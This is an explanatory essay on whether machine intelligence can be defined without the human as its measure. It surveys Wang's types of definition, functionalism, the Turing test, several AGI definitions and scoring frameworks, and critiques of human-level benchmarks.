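# Defining machine intelligence without the human as its measure

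## What would it mean to define intelligence without reference to humans?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that seem to require intelligence, but its researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is. Most of their definitions refer to humans. Elaine Rich, who wrote one of the field's early textbooks, described AI as the study of how to make computers do what people, at the moment, do better. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) objects that this view is anthropocentric, meaning that it takes human abilities as its reference point, and that what it counts as AI changes over time. Under Rich's definition, chess programming stopped being AI when programs began to beat grandmasters.

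A functional definition identifies intelligence by what a system does, whatever its material or origin and however little it resembles a person, so the word might apply to an animal, a group, a program or a network of machines. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang (2019) argues that a working definition should be close to common usage, sharply bounded, fruitful for research, and simple. Wang explains that common usage sets several limits. The word began as a name for a human capacity, so a definition that did not fit an ordinary person would be about something else. People also speak sensibly of intelligence in animals, groups and possible extraterrestrials, so a definition cannot depend on features that only humans have. It must also exclude some systems, since most people would not call a program that sorts a list intelligent.

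Michael Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in a 2018 essay that the label "AI" covers three undertakings. Human-imitative AI aims to reproduce human-level thinking in machines. Intelligence augmentation uses computers to extend what people can do, while people still do the thinking. For example, a search engine extends memory, and a translation program lets someone talk to more people. Intelligent infrastructure connects computation, data and physical things to make human surroundings safer and more useful, as in the systems behind transport, medicine or commerce.

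Human-imitative AI has the human as its reference by design, since an engineer can judge an imitation only against the original. Augmentation also includes a person in the measurement, because a translation tool, for example, is judged by how much better the translator does with it than without it. Infrastructure can be judged without either comparison. A hospital supply network that sends blood to the right wards before it spoils can be measured by its shortages and waste, without asking whether any part of it reasons as a dispatcher would. People still benefit from the network, and Jordan, who later carried the idea into economics, puts their needs at the centre, but the network can serve those needs without matching human abilities. The human comparison can return if an official grades the network by the number of clerks it replaces.

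### Anthropocentrism and anthropomorphism

Anthropocentrism is easy to confuse with anthropomorphism, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a natural tendency to project human-like qualities onto non-human things. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) gives the everyday example of a speaker who says that her computer "hates" her when it fails to connect to the projector. Nobody believes this, and it does no harm. According to the same paper, it is more dangerous when researchers write of the "minds" of language models and then attribute purposes to them.

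One example of anthropocentrism is how people judge which species is the most successful. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) points out that they tend to choose measures at which humans excel, such as technological sophistication and cultural complexity. Their mistake is in choosing these measures, not in attributing human traits to beetles or bacteria.

Anthropomorphism credits a system with too much, while anthropocentrism can credit it with too little. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes a bias of the second kind, in which an evaluator overlooks some side factor that keeps a language model from showing a competence it has. Both errors can also occur in one practice. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) lists among the field's anthropomorphic assumptions the idea that researchers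 should evaluate language models on benchmarks meant for humans. Using such a benchmark is anthropocentric because it measures the model by a human standard, and it becomes anthropomorphic when the evaluator assumes that a score means the same for the model as it does for a student.

Definitions of intelligence will always be human-centred in one sense, because humans write them. Writing about research on consciousness in animals and AI systems, Ye (2025) argues in *Anthropocentrism* that investigators cannot escape their human cognitive apparatus. That limitation still leaves open what they use as a standard. Fahrenheit fixed one point of his temperature scale by the warmth of the human body, whereas the kelvin scale, also a human invention, has no such point.

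### Agents, environments, goals and rewards

Much of the debate relies on a few terms. An agent is a system that takes in information and acts. Its environment is everything outside it that it can affect or get information from. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent's actions serve to bring about. A reward is a number that the agent receives after it acts, which turns the goal into a quantity to collect. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. A goal-directed agent observes its environment and chooses actions that bring about a goal or earn reward.

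Some writers require less of an "agent" than this. Wang describes any agent or system as a triple ⟨P, S, A⟩, where P, S and A are its sequences of percepts (inputs), internal states and actions over a period. The triple doesn't include a goal, so it would also fit a system that has none, such as a river gauge that records and transmits the water level.

### Three meanings of "functional"

"Functional" has at least three meanings here, and writers switch between them. In the input-output meaning, two systems are functionally the same when they give the same outputs for the same inputs, however they work inside. For addition, a pocket calculator and a careful clerk with a pencil are the same in this sense.

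A causal-role meaning comes from functionalism, a theory in the philosophy of mind that defines a mental state by the role it plays among other states. In a deliberately simple example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and, unless some stronger desire intervenes, wincing or moaning. This definition refers to other inner states as well as to injury and behaviour. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, makes the same point about a drinks machine, whose state S1 is partly defined by the fact that a nickel moves the machine from S1 to S2. S1 and S2 can be physically anything, provided that they have the right links to each other, the coins and the drinks.

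An item's function can also be its causal contribution to the workings of some system, as *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* summarises Robert Cummins's view. Cummins (1975) set out this contribution meaning in *Functional Analysis*. Block illustrates it with a refrigerator factory. We explain how the factory produces refrigerators by describing what each assembly line, worker and machine can do and how they fit together.

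An argument for one of these meanings does not necessarily support the others. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors who feel pain but, by a law of their nature, are disposed to behave exactly like people who feel none. One can also imagine perfect pretenders, who are disposed to behave as if in pain but feel none. Block treats these cases as the end of behaviourism, the view that a mental state is just a disposition to behave in certain ways. Functionalists therefore accuse behaviourism of what Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, calls liberalism, which is ascribing minds to things that have none. The general reason, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that different internal states could produce the same behaviour. Showing that two systems produce the same outputs therefore does not show that their internal states play the same causal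 roles.

Causal role and contribution differ just as much. Block remarks that a functional description of the factory would leave open whether the workers are humans, robots or animals. A robot and a person at the same station contribute the same thing, but nobody would infer that they have the same inner states. If the person leaves for a job in a hospital, she keeps her mind but contributes something different. When a language model answers an exam question as a good student would, its answer supports an input-output claim about that question but does not show that the model's internal states work like the student's. A case for Jordan's infrastructure rests on contribution, so it needs neither the input-output claim nor a similarity in internal states.

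### Wang's five types of definition

Wang sorts definitions of AI by the kind of similarity they require between a computer and a human being.

| Type | What has to be similar in computer and human | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Percepts, internal states and actions (P, S and A) | A faithful simulation of the brain's network of neurons |
| Behaviour | Percepts and actions (P and A) | The Turing test, in which a machine must converse like a person |
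| Capability | The solution a given to a problem p | Nils Nilsson's "employment test": the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably |
| Function | The mapping f from one problem to one solution, a = f(p) | A program for a single cognitive function, such as planning |
| Principle | The mapping F from a whole history of percepts to a whole history of actions, A = F(P) | Rationality: the best possible decision given the system's experience |

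Wang uses "function" to mean a mapping from percepts to actions, which is close to the input-output meaning and has little to do with the causal roles that philosophers mean by the word.

Every one of these comparisons involves humans, but some depend on them more than others. A structure definition describes intelligence only by reference to the brain it copies. Wang finds this too anthropocentric and likens it to confusing the aim of flying with the aim of flying like a bird, which would rule out many good designs. Behaviour definitions have a similar defect because human behaviour depends on biology and culture as well as intellect, so Wang does not expect an extraterrestrial to pass the Turing test.

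A definition based on capability still has to specify which capabilities count, and that choice can reintroduce the reference to humans. If every solvable problem counts, AI is another name for computing. Counting only the problems that nothing but a human mind can solve brings back Rich's difficulty, because each problem drops off the list once a machine solves it, and AI becomes whatever hasn't been done yet.

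Wang considers function definitions less anthropocentric, although researchers took their list of functions from the human mind, and the programs they wrote for separate functions have proved hard to combine. A principle can be less anthropocentric still, because once someone has written down the mapping F, it applies to anything with percepts and actions, without further reference to humans. Wang's own definition of intelligence, "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", is an attempt of this sort. But no principle has won general assent. Critics doubt that such varied phenomena have a neat explanation, and Wang concedes that most people will stay unconvinced until someone builds a system on such a principle and the world recognises it as intelligent.

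Wang also denies that the five types lead to the same result. A perfect simulation of a brain would not by itself reproduce human behaviour, which also depends on a body and a lifetime of experience. The choice of type also affects what could lie above human intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the usual ranking, in which narrow AI succeeds at a limited range of tasks, artificial general intelligence is roughly at human level, and superintelligence exceeds humans in practically all domains. Under a capability definition, Wang thinks machines may well pass the human level, because they keep adding to the problems they can solve while the human set stays roughly the same. Under a principle definition, he sees no room for a superintelligence beyond human comprehension, since the machine would be following principles that people already understand. That conclusion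 seems hasty, because a person can understand every rule of chess and still be unable to see why a strong program made its move.

### Two separate questions

A definition of intelligence can refer to humans, assume a goal-directed agent, do both, or do neither. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, described the field in 1988 as concerned with methods of achieving goals, in a passage that Wang quotes. McCarthy thought the methods would be similar "whether the problem solver is human, a Martian, or a computer program". His description assumes an agent with goals but does not use humans as the standard. Neither does Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition, which rates an agent by the reward it earns across many environments. Nilsson's employment test measures machines by human jobs and leaves open whether a machine has any goal of its own. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, also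 founders of AI, kept both elements, since they asked for the scope of intelligence found in human action and for behaviour suited to the system's ends. A measure of infrastructure by its contribution to a hospital or a city can do without both.

Wang's definition is a harder case. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as the product of careful abstraction from human intelligence and also as "agent-centric". Even if the abstraction removes every trace of the human standard, the definition still refers to an agent. The reply would give task success a slightly larger role, partly because people use the word "intelligence" that way when they talk about animals and human experts.

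A definition of intelligence may also still depend on humans after the word "human" is removed. In the forum post *What are some posthumanist/more-than-human approaches to definitions of intelligence and agency?*, a newcomer to AI safety suspected that people who define intelligence as the ability to pursue objectives in a variety of situations are thinking of human objectives and human situations. The newcomer offers this as an impression, without evidence, but it is a reason to check which goals and environments a definition includes before calling it neutral.

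### Four test cases

Four familiar systems are useful for testing definitions, because each has some of the marks of intelligence and lacks others.

A thermostat senses the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It has percepts, actions and something that looks like a goal. Few people would call it intelligent, so a definition that includes it needs a justification, perhaps that intelligence comes in degrees and the thermostat has very little. A definition can exclude it by requiring learning, since a simple thermostat has only the equivalent of instinct. In the study of animals, according to *A General Theory of Intelligence*, "instinct" covers innate behaviour and "intelligence" covers behaviour that an individual learns from experience.

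Ants of many species leave a scent trail as they return from food, and other ants tend to follow the stronger trail. Ants on a shorter route get back sooner, so scent builds up faster there, and eventually most ants take that route, though no single ant has compared the routes. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) uses "collective intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve more through cooperation than an individual could. Applying a definition of intelligence to an ant colony shows whether the definition requires a single agent and, if it does, whether that agent is the ant or the nest.

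A chess engine examines a very large number of possible continuations, scores the resulting positions and picks the move with the best prospects. Its goal is very clear, and the best engines beat every human player, but a chess engine can do nothing except play chess. Some people would also object to its method. Wang observes that people do not usually regard it as intelligent to solve a problem by considering every possibility, even when this works perfectly. This objection only partly applies, because engines discard most lines of play instead of following them all to the end. The method may determine whether an engine counts as intelligent under a causal-role definition, but it is irrelevant under an input-output definition.

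A language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a given text. Training sets its parameters, the numbers that govern this calculation, and in a frozen model they no longer change. Such a model can translate, write code or pick up a new pattern from a few examples in the text it receives, but doing so doesn't alter its parameters. It is unclear whether the model has a goal, because being scored on prediction during training doesn't show that the finished model pursues anything. Whether it learns depends on what counts as the system. A system that includes the training process has learned a great deal from experience, while the finished model alone has had any lasting skills from the start, like instincts.

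## Why is the human the usual measure, and is that a mistake?

The best-known test of machine intelligence, which Alan Turing proposed in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", uses a human as its standard. Turing began with a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version that later became usual, the interrogator talks to a machine and a person and has to pick out the machine.

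Turing meant the imitation game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He had the players type their messages to separate people's intellectual abilities from their physical ones. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. He also saw that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this a very strong objection, but replied only that nobody need worry about it if a machine can play the game well. Failing the game would therefore be very weak evidence against a machine's intelligence, even though success would count in its favour.

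In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French illustrated the problem with a story about an island where seagulls are the only flying things anyone has seen. Two philosophers there cannot agree on what flight is, but they are sure that seagulls fly. They decide to track a seagull on one radar screen and a candidate on another, and to accept that the candidate flies if they cannot tell the screens apart. Aeroplanes, helicopters, bats and sparrows all fail. The philosophers are testing for flight like a seagull's, and French thought that the Turing test similarly tests for human intelligence, shaped by a human body and culture. For example, an interrogator might ask how well an invented word would work as a name for a breakfast cereal, because people's answers draw on associations from a lifetime of shopping, eating and talking.

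French also expected that no computer could pass the test unless it had experienced the world as humans do. That prediction has held up less well than the story. According to Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, modern language models pass some versions of the test, but in practice the test often shows how easy people are to fool.

The islanders could have used the seagull less strictly, by comparing a candidate's range or speed with a seagull's. An aeroplane would do very well by that standard. French's argument is therefore stronger against definitions that require imitation than against those that use human performance only as a scale, as the main current definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) do.

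### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth of skill. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of mental tests, mainly through factor analysis, a statistical technique that finds groups of test scores that tend to rise and fall together. The paper leaves out physical skills and gives each of ten mental abilities 10 percentage points, so a score of 100% signifies AGI.

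| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Everything from recognising letters to composing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems in deduction, induction, planning and other people's beliefs | 0% | 7% |
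| Working memory | Holding and altering words, sounds and images in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, reasoning about and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
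| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives the GPT-5 total as 58% rather than 57%, a trivial difference. The age of the scores matters more. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its figures from their table. The 57% therefore describes a model from 2025 and can't be used to settle arguments about its successors.

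The models scored zero for memory storage on everyday requests. A tester might ask the model for an address she mentioned earlier in the day, or for the ending of a draft novel she showed it yesterday. A frozen language model can keep such information only in the text it receives. Developers work around this by giving the model very long texts, and they reduce invented facts by connecting it to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and want to test the underlying ability instead.

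That preference partly brings back the seagull problem. If a system reliably finds yesterday's address by searching a file, its user has the address, and it seems arbitrary to mark the system down because a person would have remembered it. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that long texts take a lot of computation to process, and that relying on them stops working for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. But those are faults in the system's results, which an evaluator could test directly. Some of the speed items are also closely tied to people, such as drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

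The definition is more demanding than its wording suggests. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, which Hendrycks and colleagues say is more than having a college degree. They admit that their examples are specific to English and that other weightings would be reasonable. They add that the total can mislead, since a system with 90% overall and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend reporting all ten scores.

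### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare AI with people without adopting a theory of the human mind. They argue that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities rather than processes, so an AGI need not think as humans do or be conscious. They rate systems on performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard). Below the levels in the table, they place a Level 0 for things that are not AI, such as a calculator program.

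| Level | Required performance | Narrow systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo |
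| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | The protein-structure program AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish |

A general system has to meet the standard on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals Level 1 overall, although they judged them Competent at short essays and simple coding. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) reads the framework as giving systems of about 2024 the same rating. These ratings are approximate because the framework has no benchmark. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must pass.

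A scale of human percentiles also cannot rank programs that outperform everyone. They are all at Level 5, even if one beats another. Morris and colleagues expect a superintelligence to have skills that people lack, perhaps including communication with animals, and they count these as superhuman by definition. Their scale can record that such a skill is beyond people, but not how good the system is at it.

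*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind, proposes profiling AI systems across ten mental faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition. An evaluator would give people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people each system outperforms. The paper's example profiles are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues consider it likely that some parts of human cognition are irrelevant to machines, and that machines have cognitive processes that humans lack. Their profile would miss those processes because its ten faculties come from research on people.

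The three papers also compare machines with different people. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one adult who is highly proficient at everything they test. "Human-level" means little unless we know which humans are meant, because the choice can change the result. A chess program that beats half of all adults with a secondary education may be very weak, since many of them hardly play. A program that beats half of all regular players is respectable.

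Public claims about AGI often don't say how it is defined or measured. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

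### Reasons to use a human measure

Hendrycks and colleagues use humans as the measure because they regard people as the only existing example of general intelligence. Researchers who can't agree on a definition can still agree that it should fit a capable adult, so they can check proposals against that. But French's islanders were in the same position, with seagulls as their only example of flight. A definition that excludes the only known example is too narrow, but one example isn't enough to tell which of its features are essential, and the island's philosophers needed to see a bat or an aeroplane to learn that flight doesn't require feathers.

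People are also available for testing. Psychologists have spent a century building and checking mental tests, and they know how scores are distributed in the population. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions of AGI, rates the well-educated adult highly as a standard for this reason and for its precision. It also notes that the definition does not settle whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it at every step. Morris and colleagues warn that psychologists' tests need checking before anyone applies them to computers, since they may not measure the same thing there.

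Using humans as the measure is easiest to justify for questions about work. An employer deciding whether to buy an AI system, or a government planning for unemployment, needs to know how AI systems compare with the people who do the job now. OpenAI's charter uses this comparison to define AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

But the economic argument does not support every definition of intelligence that uses humans as the measure. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score does not directly predict automation, and they do not equate AGI with economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions. Morris and colleagues add that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear price, and that law or custom may prevent people from using a capable system for a job. An economist might therefore want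 to compare machines with humans on each task without defining intelligence in human terms.

The habit also has a historical explanation. In *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World*, the historian of science Amanda Rees traces the modern idea of intelligence to nineteenth-century Europe, where it came to mean orderly, rational problem-solving. Francis Galton and others treated it as an inborn quality by which they could rank people. In Rees's account, elite European men were first the standard for other humans, and humans then became the standard for animals. Researchers compare animals with human children and rely heavily on visual tasks, although many species depend more on smell or hearing. Chimpanzees still rank above capuchin monkeys, even though Rees describes capuchins as inventive users of stone tools.

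An idea with a bad history can still be useful, so Galton's motives don't refute the human measure. The animal studies are stronger evidence against that measure because they show a specific way it goes wrong. An animal that finds food by scent can fail a visual puzzle for reasons unrelated to how well it learns.

### Are humans general?

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, February 2026) makes a more direct attack. It argues that the field's reasoning is circular, because researchers define generality by what humans can do and then present humans as the model of a general intelligence.

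Goldfeder and colleagues find circular reasoning in two common beliefs about human generality. The first is that an educated adult is general because she can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about, handling objects and thinking abstractly. They reply that evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world, and that these tasks look like a full range only because they are the ones that matter to us. The second is that humans are general because they can specialise in anything, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. They agree that people adapt extremely well, but only within the range of tasks for which they evolved. They argue that people mistake that range for everything because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

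Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player of all time. Carlsen shows how far a human can adapt to chess, yet he is far weaker than the best programs, and a programmer today can fairly easily write one that beats him. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that humans in general are bad at it.

The example does show that chess doesn't need a human scale, since engines can be ranked by their results against each other. It is weaker evidence that humans aren't general, because it concerns how well Carlsen plays, whereas generality concerns how many different things he can do. Morris and colleagues have good reason to rate the two separately. Carlsen can also cook a meal, follow a film and learn a language, while the engine that beats him can only play chess. Echolocation, which Goldfeder and colleagues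 mention in passing, is a better example because bats do it well and most people can't.

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI on two axes. The first is whether a system can already do tasks or can learn to do them. The second is the scope of those tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Hendrycks and colleagues require a system that can do what humans can do, while OpenAI's charter restricts this to economically valuable work.

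Goldfeder and colleagues reject "anything at all" as a scope because it is unachievable with finite resources, partly because of the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result about the limits of all-purpose learning methods. They reject the purely human scopes as inconsistent, since these are presented as general but cover only a subset of tasks. This second objection is mostly about the word "general". Hendrycks and colleagues say their definition concerns human-level AI, and they could drop "general" from the name without changing any test or score. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, because researchers who believe humans are general may aim no higher than copying them.

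Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) as a replacement. An SAI can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills, so it need not have those skills at the start. It also need not be a single all-purpose machine, since they expect a system that specializes in protein folding to do that task better than one that also folds laundry.

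This definition still depends on humans in two ways. First, an evaluator has to know what humans achieve to call a system superhuman, and the abstract describes the target as "anything important that we can do". Second, tasks outside the human range must have "utility", which Goldfeder and colleagues leave undefined. They mention economic value and social agreement as candidates, both of which depend on what people want. An evaluator can measure the speed of learning without comparing it to a human's, but somebody still has to choose the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues criticise OpenAI's definition because an evaluator would have to test an ever-growing list of tasks, but testing a claim that a system can learn to beat humans at any task would need a similar list.

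### General or universal?

LeCun had already made the argument in public, and in December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well across all computable environments, which is far more than most people mean when they call someone generally intelligent. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis argued that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

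Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two, and say that humans have neither kind of intelligence. Even if the brain were roughly equivalent to a Turing machine, which they consider far from obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Simple arithmetic supports the claim that humans are not universal. There are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, strings of 100 zeros and ones, and a rule can assign yes or no to each. Most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to know one is to store a separate answer for every string. No brain could hold that many answers, but no computer could either, so the same argument shows that no machine anyone will ever build is universal, including an SAI. The argument also gives every rule equal weight, although almost nobody would have a use for a rule without a pattern.

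Hassabis is right that "general" doesn't have to mean "able to do everything", and humans aren't narrow in the ordinary sense just because they can't solve most of an astronomically large set of problems. But his argument from unlimited time and memory applies to too many machines. A home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable with unlimited memory, enough time and the right program, and nobody would call it a general intelligence for that reason.

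Both sides can accept that people learn an unusually wide range of things with limited resources. Whether that range is wide enough to be called "general" depends on which tasks it is compared with, and neither side has an agreed list. Goldfeder and colleagues have a stronger argument against stopping at the human level. They allow that human performance can be a useful reference point early in development, but researchers who test systems only on human tasks will not notice what else those systems can do.

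### The Turing trap

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has a different objection to the human model, based on its effects on workers. In his 2022 essay "The Turing Trap", he argues that AI built to match human abilities tends to substitute for human labour. As machines become better substitutes, workers lose bargaining power over wages, and with it political influence, and come to depend on the people who own the machines. The trap is that those without power have no way to improve their position. AI that augments people lets them do things they could not do before, so they remain indispensable and can claim a share of what they help to produce.

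Brynjolfsson also thinks imitating humans is too modest a goal. He imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines to do all the work of ancient Greece. People would have had leisure and the goods Greeks already knew how to make, but none of the medicine or transport that came from doing new things. He believes engineers, managers and policymakers nonetheless have too much incentive to automate, for example because American taxes fall more heavily on labour than on capital.

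The weak point in Brynjolfsson's argument is the step from human-like AI to AI that replaces workers. A combine harvester looks and works nothing like a farmhand, yet it replaced many of them. A very capable system can also remain an assistant. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability, on a scale from a tool under full human control to an independent agent, and they say designers need not choose the highest level available. Brynjolfsson's argument is therefore mainly about what companies build and how they use it, and only indirectly about how to define intelligence. He also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which is compatible with his argument as long as people use its score to monitor AI and not as a target. That may be hard to ensure, since Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes train their models on material very close to the tests.

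His remedy, augmentation, is still defined in relation to humans, as it is in Jordan's scheme, but it does not require the machine to resemble them. A microscope extends human sight by showing what the naked eye cannot see, and its maker has no reason to copy the eye.

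## Can intelligence be defined by what a system does, whatever it is made of?

People name many things by what they do. A clock can run on a pendulum, a quartz crystal or dripping water, as long as it keeps time. Supporters of a functional definition argue that "intelligent" can work the same way. Their argument grew out of one about pain in the philosophy of mind.

### From pain to planning

In the 1950s a leading theory held that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state, so that pain might be the firing of certain nerve fibres. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, argued that pains are not brain states. His main example was the octopus, as quoted in the University of Notre Dame's *Putnam on identity theory*. The theory fails if even one psychological word, such as "hungry", applies to both a mammal and an octopus while the physical and chemical states behind it differ.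 Putnam proposed instead that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism". His argument relies on multiple realisability, the claim that the same mental state or capacity can exist in physically different systems.

This argument needs more than a difference in material. As Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism*, wood and metal can have the same temperature because their molecules have the same average kinetic energy, so temperature is a physical property despite the different materials. A functionalist has to claim that all the systems that could be hungry have no such physical property in common. Block thinks the burden is on opponents to suggest one.

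David Lewis also defined mental states by their causal roles. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, he reasons that a mental state is, by definition, whatever occupies a certain causal role, so if physiologists discover that a certain neural state occupies that role, the mental state is that neural state. His view could also account for octopus minds. According to the *Bibliography of the Writings of David Lewis*, he suggested in a 1969 review that a mental term may denote different brain states in different species, or even in different individuals. Although Putnam identified pain with the role and Lewis with whatever fills it, both views allow that a machine with the right states could feel pain.

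The causal role that defines a mental state has to be rich. Block imagines a theory on which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "Ouch", and worry causes a wrinkled brow. Without the words "pain" and "worry", the theory defines pain only as the first of two states that have those causes and effects. An engineer could easily build a machine that meets this description, using artificial skin, a movable brow and a recorded "Ouch", but feels nothing. A functionalist has to hope that no unfeeling machine could meet the description given by a much better psychological theory.

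The same reasoning can be applied to intelligence in three steps. First, a capacity such as planning consists in doing something, such as finding actions that lead to a chosen result. Second, physically different systems can do this. Third, any system that does it can therefore plan, whatever its material. The conclusion follows from the first two steps, but multiple realisability supports only the second. The octopus example shows that a mammal's brain is not necessary for hunger, but not that the right outputs are sufficient for it. Putnam and Lewis also had causal roles in mind, including relations among inner states, so their arguments give less support to defining intelligence by inputs and outputs alone.

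Intelligence suits a functional definition better than some other mental attributes do. Block notes that a newly made, cell-for-cell copy of a man would not remember his bar mitzvah, because the copy never had one. Remembering an event requires having been there, so function alone cannot determine whether someone remembers it. But the copy would presumably be just as good at algebra as the man. Putnam himself later gave up functionalism, and Closer To Truth's *Putnam's Machine Functionalism* lists his 1988 essay titled "Why Functionalism Didn't Work".

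### A black-box definition

Engineers test a device as a "black box" when they look only at what goes in and what comes out. Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, want a definition of intelligence that an observer could use to test a system in this way. They reject definitions from psychology, philosophy and cognitive science because those definitions are tied to the humans and other animals these fields have studied. Using those definitions for machines, they say, is like using a zoologist's definition of swimming to study submarines.

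They begin by separating intelligence from five things that people often confuse with it, and they give each a functional definition.

| Concept | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensation | A signal that triggers a particular action | A robot's battery monitor, which sends it to recharge |
| Autonomy | Acting without outside supervision or approval | A robot that moves without remote control |
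| Agency | Having a goal and making decisions to reach it | A simple control system |
| Skill | Choosing good outputs for nearly all inputs in a task | A table that lists the best move in every position of a small game |
| Sentience | Having a model of the world that includes oneself | A robot that tracks its own position |

These distinctions are useful, although the last depends on an unusual meaning of "sentience". Under that meaning, a phone that shows its own location on a map would be slightly sentient, but most people who ask whether a machine is sentient are asking about something else.

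Sritriratanarak and Garcia define intelligence as a combination of knowledge, reasoning and learning. Knowledge is information about the world, including what causes what. Reasoning covers predicting what an action will do and planning, which means choosing actions that lead to a desired state "in a timely manner". They require timeliness because a system with accurate knowledge and unlimited time could find the best plan by trying everything. Learning must improve some part of a system's knowledge or reasoning without damaging unrelated parts. A neural network that can get better at recognising cats only by getting worse at recognising dogs can therefore no longer learn unless someone enlarges it.

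In simplified notation, their measure of a system's intelligence is:

I = αK + βP/(γt) + δ(∂W/∂D) + ε(∂f/∂D) − ζ(∂t/∂D)

K is how closely the system's internal model of the world, W, matches the real world. P is how close its chosen actions bring the modelled world to its goal, and t is the time the system takes to choose them. The other terms measure learning by how much new data D improve W and the planning method f, and by how much they shorten t. The last term has a minus sign because a fall in t is an improvement. The Greek letters are weights the evaluator chooses.

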